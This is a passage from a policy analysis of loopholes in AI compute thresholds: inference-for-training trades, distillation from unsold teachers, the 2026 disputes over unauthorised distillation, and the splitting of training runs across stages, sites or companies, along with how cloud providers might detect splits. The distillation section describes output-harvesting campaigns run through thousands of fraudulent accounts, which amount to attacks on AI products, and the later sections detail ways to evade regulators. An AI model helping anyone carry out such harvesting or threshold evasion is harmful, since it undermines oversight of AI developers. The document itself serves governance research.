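A developer can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, at least one of 100 independent attempts will succeed about 99% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A test suite can do that for software, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy or an essay. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that extra inference beats extra training when the model that scores the attempts is good and the task is easy enough.

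Tools add capability without any training compute. A model that can run code doesn't have to do long arithmetic in text, and one that can search the web doesn't have to remember every fact. The Epoch and DeepMind writers pointed to OpenAI's o3, which scored significantly higher with tools than without them. Both versions have the same training compute, so they fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold.

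### How much inference replaces how much training?

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimated that, for most tasks, a developer can use about 100 times less training compute and get the same performance by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute, after which the gains level off. They estimated that in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1 million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

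Their evidence included two studies of repeated attempts. On a mathematics test, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times more training compute. On a coding test, 1,000 times more inference improved results more than 100 times more training did.

In other estimates, inference replaces less training. Ord used a ratio in which 1,000 times more inference makes up for 100 times less training. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an example in which 100 times more inference is equivalent to only ten times more training. All three estimates draw on the same 2023 study by Villalobos and David Atkinson, so they are not independent, and much of that evidence predates reasoning models.

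The newer results allow a rough check of the range that Pistillo and Villalobos gave. Epoch's tenfold saving in pre-training and Ord's thirtyfold increase in reasoning length together imply that replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which is at the high end of that range. However, the two figures come from different companies' models, and the developers also had to add reinforcement learning to make the longer reasoning useful. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models with very different amounts of compute and then match their scores through inference alone.

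Inference is also getting cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, though it warned that benchmarks may overstate small models' abilities.

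On some tasks, more inference cannot replace training. Epoch noted that reinforcement learning has let models complete some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference.

### A trade that pays for a billion queries

Suppose a developer cuts training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP and makes up the difference by using 10¹⁷ FLOP per query instead of 10¹⁵. For most tasks, this is the smallest increase in inference compute in Pistillo and Villalobos's range for that cut in training.

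- training saved = 10²⁶ − 10²⁴ = 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- extra cost per query = 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁵ = 9.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- queries before the saving is gone = 9.9 × 10²⁵ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁶ = 1 billion

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) used the same logic, adding a model's expected inference to its pre-training compute before comparing models of different sizes.

The change per query is easier to picture in tokens. If the developer pre-trains each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline, 10²⁶ FLOP gives a model with about 900 billion parameters and 10²⁴ FLOP gives one with about 90 billion. A query of 10¹⁵ FLOP to the larger model is then about 550 tokens, and a query of 10¹⁷ FLOP to the smaller model is about 550,000. The second query is long but not absurd, since Xiaomi's training attempts were already up to 150,000 tokens each.

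The break-even point depends heavily on the exchange rate.

| Inference needed to replace a hundredfold cut in training | FLOP per query | Queries before the saving is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times more | 10¹⁷ | 1 billion |
| 1,000 times more | 10¹⁸ | 100 million |
| 10,000 times more | 10¹⁹ | 10 million |

The last row applies the rate from *GATE* twice. This may not be achievable, because most single techniques shift no more than one or two orders of magnitude.

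Measured in money rather than FLOP, the saving runs out sooner, because chips are less efficient at inference. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, with 30% utilisation in training and 10% in inference. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $185 million, and the heavier query costs about 55 cents more than the lighter one. The saving lasts for about 330 million queries, a third of the number in the FLOP calculation.

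A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach a billion queries in one day. The trade is therefore a bad one for a mass product, and Pistillo and Villalobos doubted that it would be worthwhile for developers. If the cost of inference at a given level keeps falling fivefold a year, the break-even point would move to several billion queries, which such a service would still reach within days.

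A company that wants to solve 10,000 hard research problems at 10¹⁷ FLOP each needs only about 10²¹ FLOP of extra inference, a hundred-thousandth of what it saved on training. Even at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a query would cost about $56. Someone who wants one dangerous answer, such as help with a cyberattack, could also afford the extra inference. The cost of inference therefore protects a threshold in the mass market but does little in the cases that regulators worry about most.

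The ozone treaty could use fixed weights because eight tonnes of methyl chloroform did as much ozone damage as one tonne of CFC-113, whoever used it and for whatever purpose. The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute changes with the task, the model and the year, so a regulator could not write it into a rule as a fixed weight.

### Performance or avoidance?

Developers had strong commercial reasons for every shift described here. Epoch attributed GPT-5's smaller training total to better returns on post-training, the time a larger run would have taken, and pressure from competitors with better coding models. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it could scale post-training further. Cursor said its extra training was meant to improve performance on long coding tasks and make the model more pleasant to work with. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*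 claimed that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all share GPT-4o's pre-trained base, and that OpenAI returned to pre-training because it had fixed technical problems there.

None of these sources documents a developer moving computation into post-training or inference to escape a rule. Pistillo and Villalobos described potential loopholes, using hypothetical developers as examples. The timing of OpenAI's o1 is also evidence against avoidance. OpenAI announced it in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and the American order then in force mainly required developers to report.

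That is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Most leading developers don't publish their training compute or the reasons for their choices, and a company trying to stay below a threshold would use the same techniques as one trying to build a better model. Avoidance also costs less because changes that a developer would make anyway for commercial reasons can get it most of the way under a threshold.

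## Can a small model be distilled from a large uncounted one?

A developer that shifts work to post-training or inference still performs the operations itself. Distillation lets a student model benefit from computation that went into a different model, the teacher, and most rules count little or none of that computation toward the student. How much computation the developer saves depends on the method and on whether the teacher already exists.

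### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The oldest method copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while a half-trained student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. In ordinary pre-training, the developer scores the student only on the token that actually comes next. In distillation, the developer scores it on all of them, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

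- ordinary loss = −ln 0.60 = 0.51
- distillation loss = −(0.90 × ln 0.60 + 0.08 × ln 0.30 + 0.02 × ln 0.10) = 0.60

The developer then adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss. The distillation loss reaches its minimum of about 0.38 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. One example therefore also teaches the student that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

A company has the full probabilities for its own models, but a paying customer usually gets only text, which is all the second method needs. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, the developer throws out the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest as it would on any other text. Epoch AI calls this synthetic data generation and uses "distillation" only for copying probabilities, but most people in the disputes of 2026 used "distillation" for both.

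The third method fine-tunes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on another model's written reasoning. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, described an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly two millionths of the European threshold.

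The Shanghai model was also fine-tuned from Qwen and inherited its weights. The EU count would therefore include the compute used to train Qwen but not the compute used to train o1. However, the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. Few fine-tuners use nearly that much. By the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

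### When distillation saves computation

When Pistillo and Villalobos compared language models at equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5. Early results suggested larger savings. DistilBERT, from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, not counting BERT's own training. From results of this kind, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that reusing models could reduce compute by up to a factor of ten. But they relied partly on students being about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model does not necessarily perform as well.

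Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues ran a much more systematic test in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will predict text. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which the students got worse because they could no longer imitate the teacher. The researchers call this the capacity gap.

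They also found that distillation is worthwhile only under two conditions. The student's own training budget has to be modest, because with enough data or computation a model trained in the ordinary way always catches up. The teacher must also already exist or have some other use. If a developer trains a teacher only to make a single student, the student performs worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the whole budget.

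A simplified version of their cost formula has three parts:

- training the student = 6 × student's parameters × tokens
- running the teacher = 2 × teacher's parameters × the same tokens
- training the teacher = 6 × teacher's parameters × the teacher's own tokens

In this example, a student with 50 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and its teacher trained on 20 trillion. The table gives the compute required, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, for two sizes of teacher.

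| Computation | Teacher 5 times larger | Teacher 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 | 3 |
| Running the teacher | 5 | 10 |
| Training the teacher | 30 | 60 |
| **Total without the teacher's training** | **8** | **13** |

The EU exemption covers the teacher's training, but running the teacher during distillation most likely counts. If so, the student with the smaller teacher would stay under the European threshold of 10, and the one with the larger teacher would exceed it. In this example the teacher can be at most seven times the student's size. A developer could use a larger teacher by having it score only part of the text, but the student would then have less to learn from.

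Training on generated text usually takes less compute, since the teacher writes only part of the student's data. Epoch AI estimated that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4, and called this a relatively extreme case. A developer that buys generated text from another company may not know how large the teacher is, so it can only guess how much compute to count for that text.

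The small reasoning models of 2025 needed even less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples that came mostly from its R1 model. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, one pass with the 32-billion-parameter student took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. For a model of that size, distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. The student scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the same base model reached only 47% after a long run of reinforcement learning.

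### How students do on harder tasks

DeepSeek's published scores for the same students suggest how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | R1, the teacher | 32-billion student | 1.5-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 97.3% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024, a harder competition | 79.8% | 72.6% | 28.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 71.5% | 62.1% | 33.8% |

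The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 86% as high as its teacher, R1, on MATH-500 but only 36% as high on AIME. R1 was already close to full marks on MATH-500, the easier test, so the students had room to catch up. On MATH-500 alone, the smallest student would seem to have nearly matched R1.

These tests also resemble the problems that the students trained on. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged many of the students' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the students had mostly picked up its style. They had closed little of the gap on tests of knowledge and skill that the training examples did not cover. Training on long written reasoning passes on more than training on short chat answers did, so the 2023 result probably understates what a student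 can learn now.

A student model can outperform its teacher. Some students in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues predicted text better than their teachers, and Pistillo and Villalobos described game-playing agents that surpassed the agents that had taught them. In both cases the student had something besides the teacher's example, either further training of its own or a larger capacity to learn.

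The strongest claims of 2026 are hard to use as evidence because distillation was mixed with other improvements. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported Z.AI's own claim that GLM-5.4 matched models with two to three trillion parameters. Z.AI credited a new design.

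Distillation seems to transfer selected skills much better than it transfers a large model's full range of abilities. This is only partly reassuring for a regulator, because a student model that is much weaker than its teacher overall may still have the skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities, that made the teacher worth regulating.

### The unauthorised-distillation disputes

In 2026 American developers accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. In a letter to a House of Representatives committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American work and described pipelines that combined synthetic data, cleaning and reinforcement-style training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026)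 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate but objected to the fake accounts and breaches of its terms.

Its counts grew quickly. The February figures below come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), and the later ones come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

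| Developer | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The rows cover different periods, so they are only roughly comparable. Alibaba's total had also risen since an earlier letter to lawmakers, in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare.

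Anthropic said it identified the campaigns from internet addresses, account metadata, patterns of use, and reports from other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its requests with ordinary traffic. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is persuasive evidence that somebody was harvesting answers in bulk, but outsiders cannot easily check who it was, because the logs belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

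On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (MeriTalk, *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*). In their view, distillation was a core part of several of the companies' strategies and had cut their research and compute costs (ExecutiveGov, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

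None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. China's Ministry of Commerce later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, described distillation as standard practice and the accusations as an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Critics elsewhere pointed out that American developers face similar accusations over their training data.

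The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the students gained. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on all of them once would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold. They would also be a tiny share of the tokens needed to pre-train a large model, so a developer that relied on them would still have to do most of the ordinary work.

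A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The effects of tighter access may be the best evidence. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest, and The Business Times reported in late November that Z.AI had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, partly because of such safeguards. That report relies on one anonymous source, but a delay for this reason would mean the harvested data had mattered.

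### The law that followed

By late November 2026 the disputes had led to warnings and bills, but Congress had not passed a law against distillation. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) reported the first federal response in April. A White House memo, which InfoCom's *Η Ουάσιγκτον κατηγορεί την Κίνα για εκστρατείες κλοπής τεχνολογίας* (2026) summarised, promised to share information about distillers' tactics with AI companies and look for ways to hold the distillers accountable. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

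A tougher bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would make the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy models this way, blacklist them and impose sanctions, according to ITnews' *Конгрес готує санкції проти китайських компаній за крадіжку ШІ-моделей*. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). A milder bill from October would have the US standards agency, NIST, define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026).

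The Commerce Department adopted a binding rule on 19 November, but it covers chips rather than distillation. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. By making computing power scarcer for these companies, the rule gives them more reason to distil someone else's model.

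All these measures target companies that take another company's outputs. A developer that distils its own teacher model already has permission to use its outputs.

### The teacher that never goes on sale

Suppose a company trains the smaller teacher from the cost example, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It keeps the teacher on its own computers, distils a student with a count of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and sells only the student. Training the teacher took three times the European threshold, but the model on the market is under it. Pistillo and Villalobos called such a teacher "Incognito". Harned described the same route in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick.

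Companies already use unreleased models as teachers. In April 2025 Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models that it had trained with help from a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Small models are cheaper to run, so Meta had a good commercial reason to do this, and nothing suggests that it was avoiding a rule.

Current rules reach the teacher in some cases and the student in very few.

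| Rule | The unsold teacher | The student it trained |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered if the Commission treats training a student as use essential to a product | Not covered by its compute, but the Commission can classify it by its capabilities |
| California's 2025 act | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered unless its own total passes 10²⁶ |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Within the definition above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute | Covered if the teacher was a frontier model and the distillation cost over $5 million |

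California's law comes closest to covering the unsold teacher directly, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model above the compute threshold, whether or not it sells the model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find when using such models internally. But a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is below the threshold, so the law doesn't apply to it.

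New York's clause on distilled models dates from before the amendments that brought the act closer to California's, which has no such clause.

Harned doubted that the route would work in Europe, because the Act lets the Commission rely on technical tools and benchmarks as well as compute. That power matters most for a student that nearly matches its teacher. But the Commission would first have to notice the student, and a company whose count is 8 × 10²⁴ has no duty to notify the Commission. Pistillo and Villalobos made a similar point about the teacher. The route depends on whether regulators verify what companies report and look for models that companies use only internally.

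The findings of Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a company that needs only one model would waste most of its computation on the teacher. At about $185 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost some $55 million, which is a lot to pay to avoid tests and paperwork. A company that has already trained the teacher for its own research, or plans several students, pays little extra. The largest developers, which the thresholds are mainly meant to cover, are therefore best placed to use the gap.

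### A feedstock that never runs out

Feedstock and teacher models are both exempt inputs to a counted product. The Parties exempted feedstock because the reaction destroys it. A factory that wants to make ten times as much plastic needs ten times as much HCFC-22, and its government reports the larger amount even though it deducts that amount from the country's counted production.

A developer can distill several students from the same teacher. The table extends the compute example to this case, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each student needs its own training run, and the teacher runs again each time.

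| Students | Counted toward the students | Teacher's uncounted training | Uncounted training per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| 100 | 800 | 30 | 0.3 |

Each of a hundred students gains as much from the teacher as a single student would. The exemption looks less important as the number of students grows because the exempt computation becomes a smaller share of the total. An inspector can use the amount of plastic a plant made to estimate how much HCFC-22 it should have used. Nobody can estimate the size of a teacher from its student in the same way, since the student may be good because of better data or longer training of its own.

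The two exemptions also do harm in different ways. Feedstock damages the ozone layer only through the few per cent that escapes, so a perfectly sealed plant would do no damage. Distillation is meant to transfer the teacher model's capability, so careful operation cannot shrink the gap in the compute limit. A plant that leaks gas also loses something it paid for, while a teacher's owner still has the whole model after somebody harvests its answers without permission.

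In this respect a teacher model is more like a process agent. But a plant has to keep buying process agent to replace what it loses, and an inspector can count those purchases. A teacher model doesn't need replenishing, so there are no such purchases to count.

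## Can a training run be split to stay under a threshold?

Run-splitting divides the training of a single model, unlike distillation, which involves two models and so lets a developer treat the teacher's training as separate. A country gains nothing under the ozone treaty by splitting production among its plants, because its yearly total covers all of them. But an AI developer can split training between two accounts with a cloud provider or hand a half-trained model to a partner.

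How much splitting a training run helps depends on what the rule counts. If a limit applies to each training run, two smaller runs can both escape it. If it applies to each customer of a cloud provider, the developer has to divide the work between two customers. The EU counts compute per model, including the provider's later work on it. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts, monitor it afterwards, and notify the Commission once they know the model will cross the threshold. Under this rule, a company gains from training in stages only if it hides a stage, which is evasion.

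Bank customers have long used the same trick. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a customer who wants to avoid a report may deposit $9,000 on each of several days. US law makes this an offence even if the cash is legitimate. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this practice to splitting a training run.

Splitting a training run differs from splitting a bank deposit in a way that helps regulators. Each $9,000 deposit keeps its value even if the customer never combines it with the others, but a quarter of a training run is worth much less until the developer joins it to the rest. The developer therefore has to move weights or updates between the parts, and somebody may be able to see those transfers.

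### Stages, sites and successive companies

The simplest way to split a run is to train in successive stages. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training in case a machine fails, and they can load the saved weights on other machines and continue training. The finished model is about as good as one from an uninterrupted run. Seferis and Fist consider this the cheapest form of splitting, since only the logistics change.

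Pistillo and Villalobos described a developer who wants to improve on a model that is below a threshold. Training a new model from scratch with more compute would trigger extra duties, but the developer could instead keep training the old one on general data, using an additional amount of compute that is also below the threshold. The 2023 US order did not make clear whether the developer had to add the two amounts together. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because a model's general performance improved measurably, by about 2%, at around that point.

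A developer can also split a run across several sites that train at the same time. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. Within a data centre, very fast cables allow changes to be combined after every step, but sites linked by ordinary internet connections have to combine them less often and compress them heavily. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computation.

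In the third form, one company releases a model's weights, another trains the model further and releases the result, and others do the same. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid a rule, because much open-weight development already works this way.

A developer could also disguise training as another kind of computing, but Seferis and Fist argue that this can only add activity, not reduce the training itself.

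### Three companies that each add 30%

The European Commission wrote its one-third rule with ordinary fine-tuners in mind. A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of extra compute above a third of the original as a sign of such a change. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", so that most developers can build on existing models without the full set of duties.

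Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and releases the weights. Companies A, B and C then train it further in turn, and each adds 30% of the original compute, or 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Step | Compute added (10²⁴ FLOP) | Share of the original | Total behind the model (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 6.0 | – | 6.0 |
| Company A | 1.8 | 30% | 7.8 |
| Company B | 1.8 | 30% | 9.6 |
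| Company C | 1.8 | 30% | 11.4 |

Company C's version took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total to train, but nobody has to notify the Commission. Under the one-third indicator, none of the three companies becomes a provider. The original developer isn't responsible for the extra training either, because the Commission counts later work toward a provider's model only if the provider did it or someone did it on the provider's behalf.

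The guidelines tell providers to include the compute behind any weights they inherit, which would bring Company C's total to 11.4. But that instruction is for companies that are already providers, and Company C is not one. The guidelines do not tell anyone to add up successive modifications by different companies.

If a single company had added all 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its addition would have equaled 90% of the original 6 × 10²⁴. It would have become the provider, had the original compute counted toward its total, and most likely had to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. The same final total can therefore require one company to notify or none, depending on how many companies did the work.

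Several other parts of the guidelines limit this gap. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that Company C had changed the model significantly, and it can classify any model based on its capabilities. If the original developer hired the three companies, their work would count as the developer's. If they formed a consortium, its coordinator would usually be the provider. The gap is therefore widest for independent companies, which are the least likely to be planning to avoid the threshold.

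The test is stricter for a modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, because it has to compare its own compute with a third of a fixed figure instead. For a model without systemic risk, the figure is 10²³ FLOP, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and Companies A, B and C would all exceed it by a factor of more than 50. However, most modifiers can estimate the original compute because they can get the number of parameters from the weights.

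Adding the steps together would make Company C responsible for 11.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it had contributed less than a sixth of that, and it would need reliable figures from everyone before it in the chain. Counting only companies that make a minimum contribution would not solve the problem either. With the 15% minimum that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested, each of the three companies would count, but seven companies that each added 14% would together add 98% without any of them reaching the minimum.

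A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, used another design. It set a fixed limit for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost above $10 million, and classed copies with less fine-tuning as derivatives of the original model, so even a slightly modified model would have remained covered. But the bill applied only to models that already exceeded its main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a chain that started from a smaller model would also have fallen outside it.

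The Commission is stricter about split systems elsewhere in the Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several linked AI systems as one if they jointly influence a decision about a person, and assess split designs as a whole "to prevent circumvention". Those guidelines cover how companies use AI systems, and the rule for modified models has no similar provision.

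The one-third rule matters little while most fine-tuning is small, and the Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach its limit at first. Some now exceed it, including Cursor's Composer 2.5, whose extra training was about 17 times the limit.

### What cloud providers could check

When a developer hides a split, the regulator first has to discover that the parts belong together. Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could usually do this. They assume that fewer than ten providers have the equipment for the largest training runs. Those providers already identify their customers and record what hardware each one rents, for how long, and how much data moves between machines, without reading anyone's code or data.

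Seferis and Fist also assume that providers would share reports on large workloads with each other or with a central body, which providers now do only in part. They see the main obstacle as political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. If detection forced a developer to take three years or more, they would count that as success, because competitors would have moved ahead.

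The provider would start by comparing each workload with three limits:

- **Total operations**, because a large model needs many of them.
- **Operations per second**, because a developer in a hurry needs them quickly.
- **Data exchanged between machines each second**, because chips that train one model together have to keep it synchronised.

A workload that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training". The provider clears only workloads below all three. It then adds up each customer's suspicious workloads that run one after another, and also those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, an inspector investigates further.

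The speed limit matters because it applies however many pieces the run is split into. Spread over three years, 10²⁶ operations come to about 10¹⁸ a second. A developer that wants to finish in 100 days needs about eleven times that speed, whether it runs one workload or twenty in succession.

Seferis and Fist suggest screening workloads from 10²⁴ operations when the legal limit is 10²⁶. If providers screened only workloads above 10²⁶, they would never examine the pieces of a split run. With screening from 10²⁴, a developer would need more than 100 pieces to keep each one below the screening level for total operations, and the pieces might still exceed the limits for speed or data exchange.

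The same margin would be harder to apply in Europe. A hundredth of the EU threshold is 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so providers would have to examine far more ordinary work. Even a cutoff of 10²⁴ would produce many false alarms, because a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP each uses that much every day without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, and they expect the added burden to be modest because so few companies are involved.

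### Where the checks would fail

Seferis and Fist didn't test their proposed checks on a provider's records, and they noted that public datasets of cloud workloads do not represent frontier training. Without a trial, nobody knows how many legitimate workloads the checks would flag or whether the limits could be set low enough to work.

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would miss parts that could train almost independently, because it recognises parallel parts by the data that passes between them. Such independent training might become possible with mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. A developer could train the sub-networks separately and combine them with a short final stage of training. Researchers have tried this only at small scale. If it worked for frontier models, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need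 chips that can certify what they have computed. Building this into hardware would take an estimated two to four years.

Ordinary parallel training leaves a much clearer trace. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one update is about 200 gigabytes. Over 100,000 updates, each copy would send about 20,000 terabytes. Early experiments with distributed training cut such traffic about 500-fold, but the same reduction here would still leave 40 terabytes per copy, sent at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist argue that this would stand out, because a training run doesn't normally need to send data outside its data centre.

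Traffic between data centres is becoming weaker evidence that a company has split a training run to stay under a threshold. Developers may want to train across several sites because no single site can get enough electricity, so honest companies would produce this traffic too. Regulators could ask companies to declare such runs, then look for undeclared traffic.

The method also has two gaps. It looks for patterns in one customer's work, so Companies A, B and C would appear as three unrelated customers. It also relies on cloud providers as observers, but some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, where the company that keeps the records is also the one the rule is meant to restrain.

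### How large distributed training has become

The experiments that Seferis and Fist relied on used models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained at four sites with eight chips each. In 2026 a group published Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model it had trained over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reported that its developers compressed the updates exchanged between machines 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the machines still spent 94.5% of their time computing. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

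At the other end of the scale, Sevilla and Troynikov examined in a 2025 study whether developers could join very large data centres into one training system to get around limits on the local power supply. Their example linked 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and used 10 gigawatts of power. They concluded that this was technically feasible, though nobody built such a system for the study.

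Rahman asked whether a developer could train a large model at many small sites, each too small to require registration. He used the strictest proposal he had found, from Scher and colleagues (2025), which would ban pre-training above 10²⁴ FLOP internationally and require registration of all but very small clusters. His simulator assumes slow connections of 100 megabits per second, a two-year limit, and performance extrapolated from published experiments. The results are estimates because nobody has done such a run at the larger sizes.

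At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training over such connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. The table shows the hardware cost for four sizes of run, after allowing for the computation lost when copies of the model drift apart. Small sites also have too little memory for the model size that the compute would justify, so the developer trains a smaller model for too long. The last column gives the compute that would produce a model of the same quality in one well-designed run.

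| Compute target (FLOP) | Estimated hardware cost | Equivalent in one well-designed run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

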